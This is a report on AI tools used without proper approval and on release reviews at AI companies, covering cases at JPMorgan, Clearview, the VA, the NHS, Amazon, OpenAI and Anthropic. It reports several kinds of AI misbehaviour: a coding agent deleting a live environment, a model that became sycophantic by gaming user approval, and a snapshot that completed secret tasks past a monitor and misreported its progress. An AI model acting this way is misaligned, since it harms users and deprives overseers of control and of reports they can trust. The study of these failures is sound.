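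Reviewers could have caught an error this large without reading the formula. In the simple model, losses exceed the correct VaR on one day in twenty, but exceed half that amount on about one day in five. Over 60 trading days, losses would therefore exceed a correct model's VaR about three times and the faulty model's about twelve times. A three-month trial alongside the old model would probably have revealed the problem, but the office would have been over its limit for those months.

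According to Forensic Legibility, the new model hid breaches that the old one would have revealed, but other traders and journalists noticed the unusually large positions. In April 2012 the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, dismissed their concerns as a "tempest in a teapot". The bank later investigated, published its findings, and returned the office to its original job of managing the bank's own assets and liabilities. Regulators imposed more than $1 billion in fines.

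The spreadsheet error was only part of the cause. The office broke its risk limits hundreds of times, so its managers might have ignored a correct figure too. People still dispute whether the error was an accident.

### Clearview AI's free trials

JPMorgan's reviewers saw the model before the bank relied on it, but many American police chiefs had no chance to review Clearview AI's face recognition software because they didn't know their officers were using it. The software searches a huge collection of pictures for the face in a photograph. Reason reported that Clearview offered free 30-day trials directly to employees. An officer could start one without asking anybody for money.

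In April 2021 BuzzFeed News published a table of 1,803 publicly funded agencies whose employees had used or tested Clearview AI's facial recognition software before February 2020. The data covered more than 7,000 people, or about four per agency. At most agencies, the users were probably individuals trying the tool, but a few agencies used it heavily. Employees of US Customs and Border Protection ran 7,500 searches while the agency had no contract with Clearview, according to Business Insider.

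The data came from an anonymous source, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed them, so BuzzFeed News asked the agencies. According to FlowingData (2021), 335 agencies confirmed that employees had tested or worked with the software, 210 denied it, and 1,161 did not respond.

Techdirt's *Documents Show Hundreds Of Cops Have Run Clearview Searches* (2021) quotes BuzzFeed's finding that 34 organisations did not know their employees had signed up for Clearview until reporters asked, and that another 69 first denied any use and then discovered some. If all 103 are among the 335 agencies that confirmed using the software, nearly a third of those agencies had not known about the use or had wrongly denied it.

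Those 69 corrections also cast doubt on the 210 denials that remain. If 279 agencies originally said no, at least 69 of them, about a quarter, were wrong. Techdirt suspects that some were pretending, but an official could easily have made the mistake honestly, because a personal trial leaves no invoice or contract. A police captain in California told BuzzFeed, "Absent of your inquiry, we never would have known about it." In Vallejo, California, police command staff learned of their department's use when Open Vallejo (2021), a local news site, asked for comment.

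Some officers had looked up their own friends and relatives. Such searches invade people's privacy even if the software works perfectly, so testing its accuracy would not have prevented the harm. Supervisors needed to know who was searching for whom, and why.

Five agencies told BuzzFeed they would pause or ban Clearview's software. Clearview had added features in autumn 2020 that made searches easier to audit, but Reason points out that these help only if police leaders know their officers are using the tool. Slashdot's *Clearview AI Offered Free Facial Recognition Trials To Police Around the World* summarises a later BuzzFeed investigation, which found nearly 14,000 searches by organisations outside the United States. Many officers, from Canada to Finland, had searched without their superiors' knowledge or permission.

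The leaked data show how many searches people ran but not what they did with the results, so the case is better evidence of how easily a tool can spread than of how much work came to depend on it.

### A script for cancelling contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, sent software engineer Sahil Lavingia to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans. Lavingia had never worked in government or health care. He started on 17 March and the next day wrote a program to assess the contracts, using AI to help with the code. Lavingia told ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation that obtained the program, that nobody could have reviewed 90,000 contracts by hand in the time allowed. The VA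 puts the number of contracts at 76,000.

The program used an older OpenAI language model that the VA already had under contract. It gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or roughly 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract's number and total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Its instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but ProPublica found that they left important terms undefined.

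The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes used an irrelevant number from the page or an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were available in public databases. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same improbable figure repeated.

Other mistakes concerned what hospitals need. The model flagged contracts for internet connections because they were "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had found no information about that contract, so it treated the work as administrative. ProPublica found that the program's developers added corrective instructions only where the model had flagged too few contracts, and apparently none for contracts it had flagged wrongly.

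ProPublica describes no test of the program before Lavingia ran it on real contracts. The main safeguard came after that run, when he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top. He said the VA cancelled nothing "without human review". He also said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that decisions followed "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by specialists, contracting officials and senior leaders. Other employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel. One email limited their justification to 255 characters, about 40 words. ProPublica does not establish whether the same limits applied to Lavingia's list.

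It is uncertain how much the program influenced the VA's cancellations. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. Democratic members of a Senate committee counted 655 cancellations in all. If the program had flagged 2,000 of 76,000 contracts and the VA had cancelled 655 without looking at the list, about 17 cancelled contracts would have been on it by chance, which is not many fewer than two dozen.

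Two dozen is a minimum, because the VA had not published a reliable list of cancellations. Two senators complained that the list it gave them in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", according to ProPublica. With a complete list, researchers could check whether the VA cancelled flagged contracts more often than similar ones that the program had passed. Even a large difference would not prove that staff had followed the program, since they might have reached the same conclusions on their own.

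The contracts that the program flagged and the VA cancelled included one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Kasperowicz said the cancellations would not harm veterans' care and called the review a "commonsense precedent". The VA would not say whether it would keep using the program. DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he gave an interview about his work. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) that some of the savings DOGE claimed across government were incorrect or lacked supporting evidence. The finding covers far more than this program, but it suggests that checking was weak outside the VA too.

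### AI note-takers in English health care

One person wrote the VA's program on a short deadline. In England, many doctors and hospitals separately started using AI tools that record and transcribe a consultation and write a summary for the patient's record. NHS England, which runs the health service there, promoted these tools in April 2025 and set minimum standards for them. On 9 June it warned that some products that failed the standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to a letter seen by Sky News (2025).

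Essex LMC, a committee that represents local family doctors (GPs), set out requirements for note-taking tools in its guidance *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026). Before using one, a GP practice had to assess the risks to patients and to their data. The product had to pass security tests and connect to NHS record systems. If it summarised medical information, its supplier also had to register it as a class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class.

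Suppliers approached practices and hospitals directly. BusinessCloud reports that organisations often used unapproved products on free trials or without formally commissioning them. Earlier that year, the health secretary, Wes Streeting, said he had heard "down the pub" of clinicians using the tools before their employers had caught up. He said he was not encouraging this, but welcomed it as a sign that staff wanted change.

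Doctors had a strong reason not to wait. NHS England later estimated that the tools could save two or three minutes per patient. At that rate, a doctor who saw 25 patients a day would save about five hours a week, as much as the insurance company's claims assistant saved each of its makers. Approved alternatives were also hard to get in some places. Essex LMC said that delays in approving connections to GPs' record systems had left practices with uneven access to suppliers that met the standards.

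Some practices could not easily have carried out the checks. David Wrigley, deputy chair of the British Medical Association's GP committee, accepted that GPs had responsibilities but said they lacked the technical knowledge to assess the products. He wanted NHS England to assess them instead. A central assessment would have saved effort, because hundreds of organisations were supposed to examine many of the same products.

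In its letter, NHS England told organisations to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not comply. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports that the letter also placed liability for unapproved products on the hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician. This made it riskier for users to bypass approval but did not shorten the wait for an approved product. A spokesperson told Sky News that the NHS was working with organisations and suppliers to keep products compliant.

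Sky News did not report any patient being injured because of an unapproved note-taker. The letter warned of possible harm, including clinical mistakes and data breaches, and did not give the number of organisations involved. The case shows widespread use without the required checks, but not how dangerous that use was.

NHS England then made approved products easier to find. In January 2026 it published a registry of 19 suppliers that had certified their own compliance, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. By October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30. The registry only partly meets Wrigley's request, because NHS England checks that suppliers have submitted complete evidence, but each local organisation still has to judge the product and decide for itself.

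NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* limits pilots to four months and prohibits using them to avoid the standards. A practice that has used an AI note-taker for a year can therefore no longer justify it by calling it a trial.

In July 2026 the medicines regulator, the MHRA, confirmed in guidance that some products that only transcribe and summarise, for a clinician to review, are not medical devices. A year earlier, NHS England had told practices that any product that summarised medical information must be one. Some doctors who had gone ahead may therefore have failed to meet a requirement that the regulator later judged unnecessary, though the safety and data protection checks still apply.

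The new boundary between medical devices and other products depends on what a product does, and suppliers can change that with an update. If a note-taking tool starts suggesting diagnoses, it becomes a medical device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) tells hospital boards to have a process for reviewing such changes.

### A coding agent at Amazon

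Amazon's engineers were using an approved tool, the coding agent Kiro. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, launched Kiro in July 2025, and Amazon set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. The relevant check was on individual changes to live systems, which normally needed a second person's approval.

In February 2026 the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* described how that check had failed. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use to examine their costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers involved had not needed anyone else's approval.

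Amazon disputed the report, attributing the interruption to "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the problem. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

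Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts are compatible on the missing approval. Amazon says the engineer's permissions were too broad, and it responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It disagrees with the newspaper about whether the use of an AI agent made any difference.

Amazon is right that an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the system by hand. But an agent could make such accidents more likely, for instance if it chose drastic repairs more often than people do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. It could test this by comparing outages per thousand changes made with and without an agent, for similar work and with the same permissions.

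They also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon initially said that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be accurate if the incident affected only internal systems, but Amazon did not explain the difference in its post.

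A similar argument followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was gone before managers met to discuss them (cited in Fortune, 2026). Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

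Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that Amazon temporarily tightened its practices. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November the company had revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. Whatever prompted the revision, it should weaken one incentive for engineers to give an agent work they would rather do by hand.

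### How the five cases got past a gate

Three of the cases match one of the five routes past a gate fairly closely, and the other two are less clear.

| Case | Gate or check | What happened | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Review of new risk models | The bank approved a model that its reviewers had called error prone | A decision-maker overrules or shortens the review |
| Clearview AI | Whatever approval each agency required | Employees signed up for free trials | Staff adoption |
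| Veterans Affairs | Staff review of the program's results | The program assessed real contracts within days, with no reported test beforehand | A shortened review, under a 30-day deadline |
| NHS note-takers | Safety, privacy and security checks | Clinicians and organisations used products that did not meet the standards | Staff adoption, with some trials standing in for approval |
| Amazon | A second person's approval of changes | An engineer's permissions allowed the agent to make changes without it | None exactly; a faulty permission setting removed the check |

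JPMorgan had approved its model, so it was not strictly a de facto production system. It belongs here because the approval achieved little, as the reviewers found a serious weakness but nobody made the model's use conditional on fixing it.

The causes also differ. The delay in getting approval is a good explanation for the use of note-takers, since doctors could save hours each week and some had trouble getting an approved product. At JPMorgan, it is more convincing that the benefits and risks fell on different groups. The analyst worked for the traders, who benefited from a low risk figure, while the whole bank would bear the loss. Both explanations fit the Clearview trials, because officers gained a useful tool immediately and the people whose faces they searched for had no say.

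None of the five cases began with a supplier switching on an AI feature, although the infrastructure managers in the Australian interviews repeatedly complained about suppliers doing this. Such features may cause less harm, or the problems they cause may look like ordinary software faults, so reporters don't cover them.

The VA, NHS England and Amazon all described a person as the safeguard or the cause of the problem. VA employees were supposed to check the list, clinicians to check the notes, and the engineer to have narrower permissions. How much protection a person provides depends on the time and information they have. A contracting specialist with a week and the full contract could catch a mistake about ceiling lifts that someone with a few hours and space for one sentence might miss.

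### Why these cases became public

All five cases became public because something went wrong or someone disclosed information. JPMorgan's loss was too large to hide. Anonymous sources supplied the Clearview data and the VA program, Sky News and HSJ saw NHS England's letter, and employees described Amazon's outage to the Financial Times.

A harmful AI tool can escape notice when its use is not disclosed. The VA's contract cancellations were already politically controversial, but according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, AI's prominent role in choosing which contracts to cancel was not disclosed until ProPublica's reporters obtained the code.

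Public bodies are easier to investigate than companies. Legislators can demand their records, and many have official inspectors who publish what they find. FedScoop reports that in 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, which created risks for patients. A private hospital company with the same problem might discover it in an internal audit and never publish the results.

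Differences in how often outsiders learn of failures could greatly distort the published record. If companies and public bodies each had 100 failures, and outsiders learned of 20 at public bodies but only two at companies, a reader of the published cases could easily conclude that government was ten times as careless. Published cases can show how a tool came into use without approval, but not which kind of organisation lets this happen most often or what share of unapproved tools cause harm.

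The Clearview data are less vulnerable to this problem because they came from a record of who used the software, whether or not anything had gone wrong. They include officers who ran a search and forgot about it as well as those who misused the tool. They cover only one product, but they come closer than the other four cases to a count of everyone who used a tool without formal approval.

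## Release reviews at AI companies

AI developers also review their own models before release. Testers look for dangerous abilities and unsafe answers, and somebody decides whether the results are good enough. The same company usually designs the tests, employs the testers and picks the launch date, while its rivals prepare similar products. The best-documented disputes about these reviews concern two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

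### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models. In 2021 the two companies set up a review body, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft describes the board's safety reviews as comprehensive and says the companies created the process well before any law required one. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed.

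On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about Sydney, a chatbot in the Bing search engine. When the user threatened to report its rudeness, Sydney allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*) could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled those that American users received three months later, when Microsoft launched its new Bing. According to Semafor, another user wrote that the bot should be removed or "fixed completely". The forum's customer service representative seemed not to know what either user was talking about.

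A trial with real users can reveal such faults before a launch, but only if complaints reach the people running it. After the American conversations made headlines, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft's chief technology officer said such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab", which may be right, but a user had already found one in November.

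The claim became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft's account has changed over the years. Semafor and Mollman reported its February 2023 statement, and Fortune (2023) reported the one from March. The last two versions come from *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary by the Indian news site Madhyamam Online of a later investigation by The New Yorker.

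| Date | What Microsoft said |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Sydney was a chat feature "based on earlier models" that Microsoft began testing in India in late 2020 |
| March 2023 | The new Bing had been using GPT-4 for the past five weeks |
| June 2024 | The tests in India did not involve GPT-4 |
| Probably June 2024 | Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India |

Madhyamam Online dates the final statement to after The New Yorker's April 2026 article, but it probably came soon after the denial. The February 2023 statement could be literally true, since a test that began with older models in 2020 might have used GPT-4 by 2022, but the denial contradicts the confirmation.

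Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of the reporting, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

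Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that both men later founded their own AI companies, which is a reason to treat their criticism of Altman with care. But Amodei left OpenAI about two years before the complaint on the forum, so his memos can't be evidence about this test.

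Microsoft's confirmation is better evidence because the company had previously denied the same thing. However, as Madhyamam Online reports it, Microsoft confirmed only which model it tested, not whether the safety board had cleared it. The confirmation also doesn't show that GPT-4 wrote the rude replies, since Microsoft had used the name Sydney for older models too.

Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 went through the board's process is consistent with Kokotajlo's account, because the review could have taken place after the Indian test and before the public launch. The wording of the review requirement may have allowed this. A company could argue that a limited test is neither a "first release" nor a "deployment", although there is no sign that Microsoft did. A rule requiring review before the first outside user got access would clearly have covered the test.

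Nobody has published evidence of why the test went ahead. Microsoft had wanted to catch up with Google in search for years, which may have made an early test attractive. The race between the two companies probably wasn't the reason, because it only really began after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a week after the complaint appeared.

### A launch date for GPT-4o

The launch date played a much clearer part in the case of GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI had to test the model under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for catastrophic risks that it had first published five months earlier.

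In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. The Post relied on three anonymous sources who knew about the events. The testers fit their work into one week, despite complaints from staff. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing started.

OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It said it had held dry runs and could have released an earlier, already tested version of the model instead.

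Dry runs are a reasonable answer to part of the complaint, because a team that has already written its test software and practised using it can get through the tests faster. But practice doesn't create time to investigate a surprising result. Suppose the tests take five working days if nothing goes wrong and ten if a result needs a second look, which happens with one model in five. A one-week slot would be long enough for four models out of five, but for the fifth, somebody would have to argue for postponing a date that the company's leaders had already chosen.

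The earlier version is a stronger defence because it lets reviewers reject the final model without cancelling the launch. The launch would only be less impressive, which a manager is more likely to accept. The defence depends on the earlier version being good enough to launch, and on its tests still being valid for the product that customers would get. If the company had added a new voice feature since those tests, for example, the reviewers would still have had to test the feature.

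Many of the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, according to the Post. They objected that OpenAI had treated its new rules as an afterthought. In August 2024 OpenAI published the model's system card, which rated the overall risk as medium, low enough for release under the rules at the time. The rating supports the decision to launch, but it is little evidence that the process was sound. A sound process matters most when a model ought to fail, because a rushed test is more likely to miss the danger.

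Complaints about shorter tests continued in April 2025, when The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". Automated tests can save a lot of time, so a shorter review is not necessarily weaker. To judge whether OpenAI's reviews had become weaker, outsiders would need to know which tests the company had dropped and which it had only made faster.

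### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after giving more weight to numbers that looked good than to warnings from its own testers. It had finished its tests, so a lack of time was not the obvious problem.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

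The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives scores and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. OpenAI added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new scores weakened the influence of the main ones, which had kept sycophancy under control. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

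OpenAI then ran automated tests of the combined model's ability and behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Finally, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

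OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the measurements, and it launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well in the test too. A larger test would only have measured approval more precisely. If the model encouraged one user in a hundred to make a bad decision, and that user was delighted and pressed thumbs-up, the harmful conversations would count in the model's favour however many users took part. The testers were useful because they were judging something other than user approval.

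OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The speed of this reversal is a reason to review changes leniently when a company can undo them, but withdrawing a model does not undo what people did on its advice. If 200 million people had used the update and one in 100,000 had acted on harmful encouragement, that would have been 2,000 people.

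OpenAI's strictest rules did not cover flattery by its models. The version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) published on 15 April, ten days before the update was complete, deals with risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI had just moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to other policies. One of those policies, its published specification for how models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

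OpenAI has promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it can only measure them indirectly and the A/B tests look good. It also decided to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to try some models with volunteers first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

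A company that promises to listen to its testers must still decide how many objections should block a launch. Suppose five people test each model, and each has a 10% chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless one. If one objection were enough, the company would hold back 41% of its harmless models. If it required two, it would hold back only 8%. Requiring two would still catch most bad models. If each tester had a 50% chance of noticing a real fault, at least two would notice it 81% of the time. These figures assume that the testers form their opinions independently. If they discuss the model first, one confident colleague could persuade all the others, so the company should collect their opinions before they talk.

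OpenAI's account of its failed review is unusually frank, and much of it is embarrassing enough that the company had little reason to invent it. The account omits how many testers objected and who made the decision, and it mentions no deadline or competitor. Schedule pressure may have contributed, as it may in any launch by a company with strong rivals, but this case is evidence that the review lacked the right test and gave testers no power to stop a release.

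### Clauses that let a gate follow rivals

The same version of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response to a competitor. Normally, a model with "High" capability in one of the dangerous areas needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model with "Critical" capability, the higher level, also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides and can do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

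The exception applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then reduce the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

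OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards make less difference once a rival releases an equally capable model without them. Suppose 100 people want an AI's help with an attack and OpenAI's safeguards turn 90 of them away. If no other model can help, the safeguards stop all 90. If 80 of the 90 use the rival's model instead, the safeguards stop only ten, while legitimate users still face the same delays and refusals.

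But every company could make this argument. Suppose OpenAI and two other developers each have safeguards that score 9 out of 10, and one of the others cuts its safeguards to 5. OpenAI could then drop to 6 and still be more protective, and so could the third developer if it had a similar clause. If the least careful company later fell to 3, the other two could drop to 4. OpenAI wrote the third condition to "avoid a race to the bottom", and it does keep OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but it ties the lowest permitted standard to whichever capable developer is least careful.

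The condition about overall risk may not stop this in practice. A fall from 9 to 4 would surely matter, but OpenAI would assess one reduction at a time, and each might look small next to what a rival had already done. OpenAI would also make the assessment itself, just when a competitor's launch meant it had the most to lose by waiting. Outsiders would at least hear about the decision, because the company has to announce it.

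People outside a company might find it hard to judge whether a safeguard has been reduced if they don't know exactly how strong it has to be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version clearly better than the old one, but complains that its sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

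Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy and withdrew a promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Anthropic changed its policy because of what rivals might do, whereas OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has released a dangerous system.

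OpenAI's clause probably still applies. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest one in force, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, confirms that the company still uses the framework. But OpenAI is replacing at least part of it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the company needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it would require before continuing major training runs. OpenAI could drop the clause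 from the new rules or extend it to training.

Under a stricter-sounding rule in the companion document, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further protections if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A rival's behaviour might therefore justify lower safeguards under one document but not the other, unless OpenAI also changed its view of what was acceptable.

### Launches that a review delayed

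The framework has also slowed a launch. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and expanded its tests of the safeguards.

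On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, now considered the safeguards sufficient, and would make the model available soon. Only a group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals in any of its three August and September posts about Astra, although it had plenty of competition.

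The review was only one cause of the delay. Earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards while it improved security. A company that has just had a serious accident may be more willing to obey its own rules, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without the incident.

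OpenAI's compliance is also debatable. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some work and continued other work under tighter controls. On 28 August, four days before it confirmed Astra's rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions. It may have regarded the new controls as meeting the standard. If so, OpenAI wrote the standard, decided that it had met it, and restarted the work within three weeks.

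Even so, the delay seems to have been costly. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. The announcement also had some promotional value, since it presented Astra to customers as exceptionally capable. OpenAI had not published a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how late the model was.

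In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone would be able to download. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were public. It released the model on 5 August, a few weeks later than planned. OpenAI could not reverse this release, whereas it could withdraw the GPT-4o update in a day. A company has a better reason to wait when it can't reverse a launch, and its reviewers can explain that reason more easily.

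OpenAI announced both delays itself, while the Indian test and the hurried week in May 2024 became public through former employees and anonymous staff. As with the cases from other organisations, these sources can't show how often companies skip or rush reviews. A company could also postpone an unannounced launch by a few days to fix a fault that reviewers found, and the public would probably never know.

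OpenAI probably has some of the missing information, because its framework requires it to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations. OpenAI could publish an annual count of how often the group asked for more tests or stronger safeguards, how often the chief executive overruled it, and how many planned launch dates moved as a result. These figures would reveal little about any particular model, but they would let outsiders compare a year of heavy competition with a calmer one.

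## Use of unreleased models inside AI companies

The users in India who complained about Sydney did so on a public forum. When an AI company gives an unreleased model only to its own staff, there are no outside users to complain, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. They are less likely to notice this than any other way that a tool comes into use without approval. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it already does useful work. Such use can be extensive. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code.

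Staff often use a more powerful version of a model than customers will get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal agents that can read and change a company's private code and start training runs. A review before release comes too late to control this use, since staff may have depended on the model for weeks by then. There may also be no internal launch to trigger an earlier review, because a model can move gradually from experiments to everyday work, as the insurance company's claims assistant did.

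Companies have good reasons to let staff use a model before customers do. Employees are few and known by name, many of them understand the technology, and their employer can monitor every session and withdraw the model within minutes. Staff may also find faults before they reach customers. But these advantages depend on someone monitoring the sessions, and on the model having no access to anything it could damage before that person reacts.

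### Anthropic's 24-hour gate

In February 2026 Anthropic for the first time added a check that a model had to pass before staff could use it. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that Anthropic later gave it only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff could use a *snapshot* of earlier models, a copy saved during training, as soon as the tests run during training suggested it was ready, and could immediately use it in coding agents. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that Anthropic worried a misaligned version, one with aims its developers did not intend, might act against the company from inside its own systems.

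For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding agents and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks at the same time. They replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. The team then made a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Staff use began on 24 February.

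The team had found no sign of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead, though it had also found some warning signs. The snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have finished steps that it had made up.

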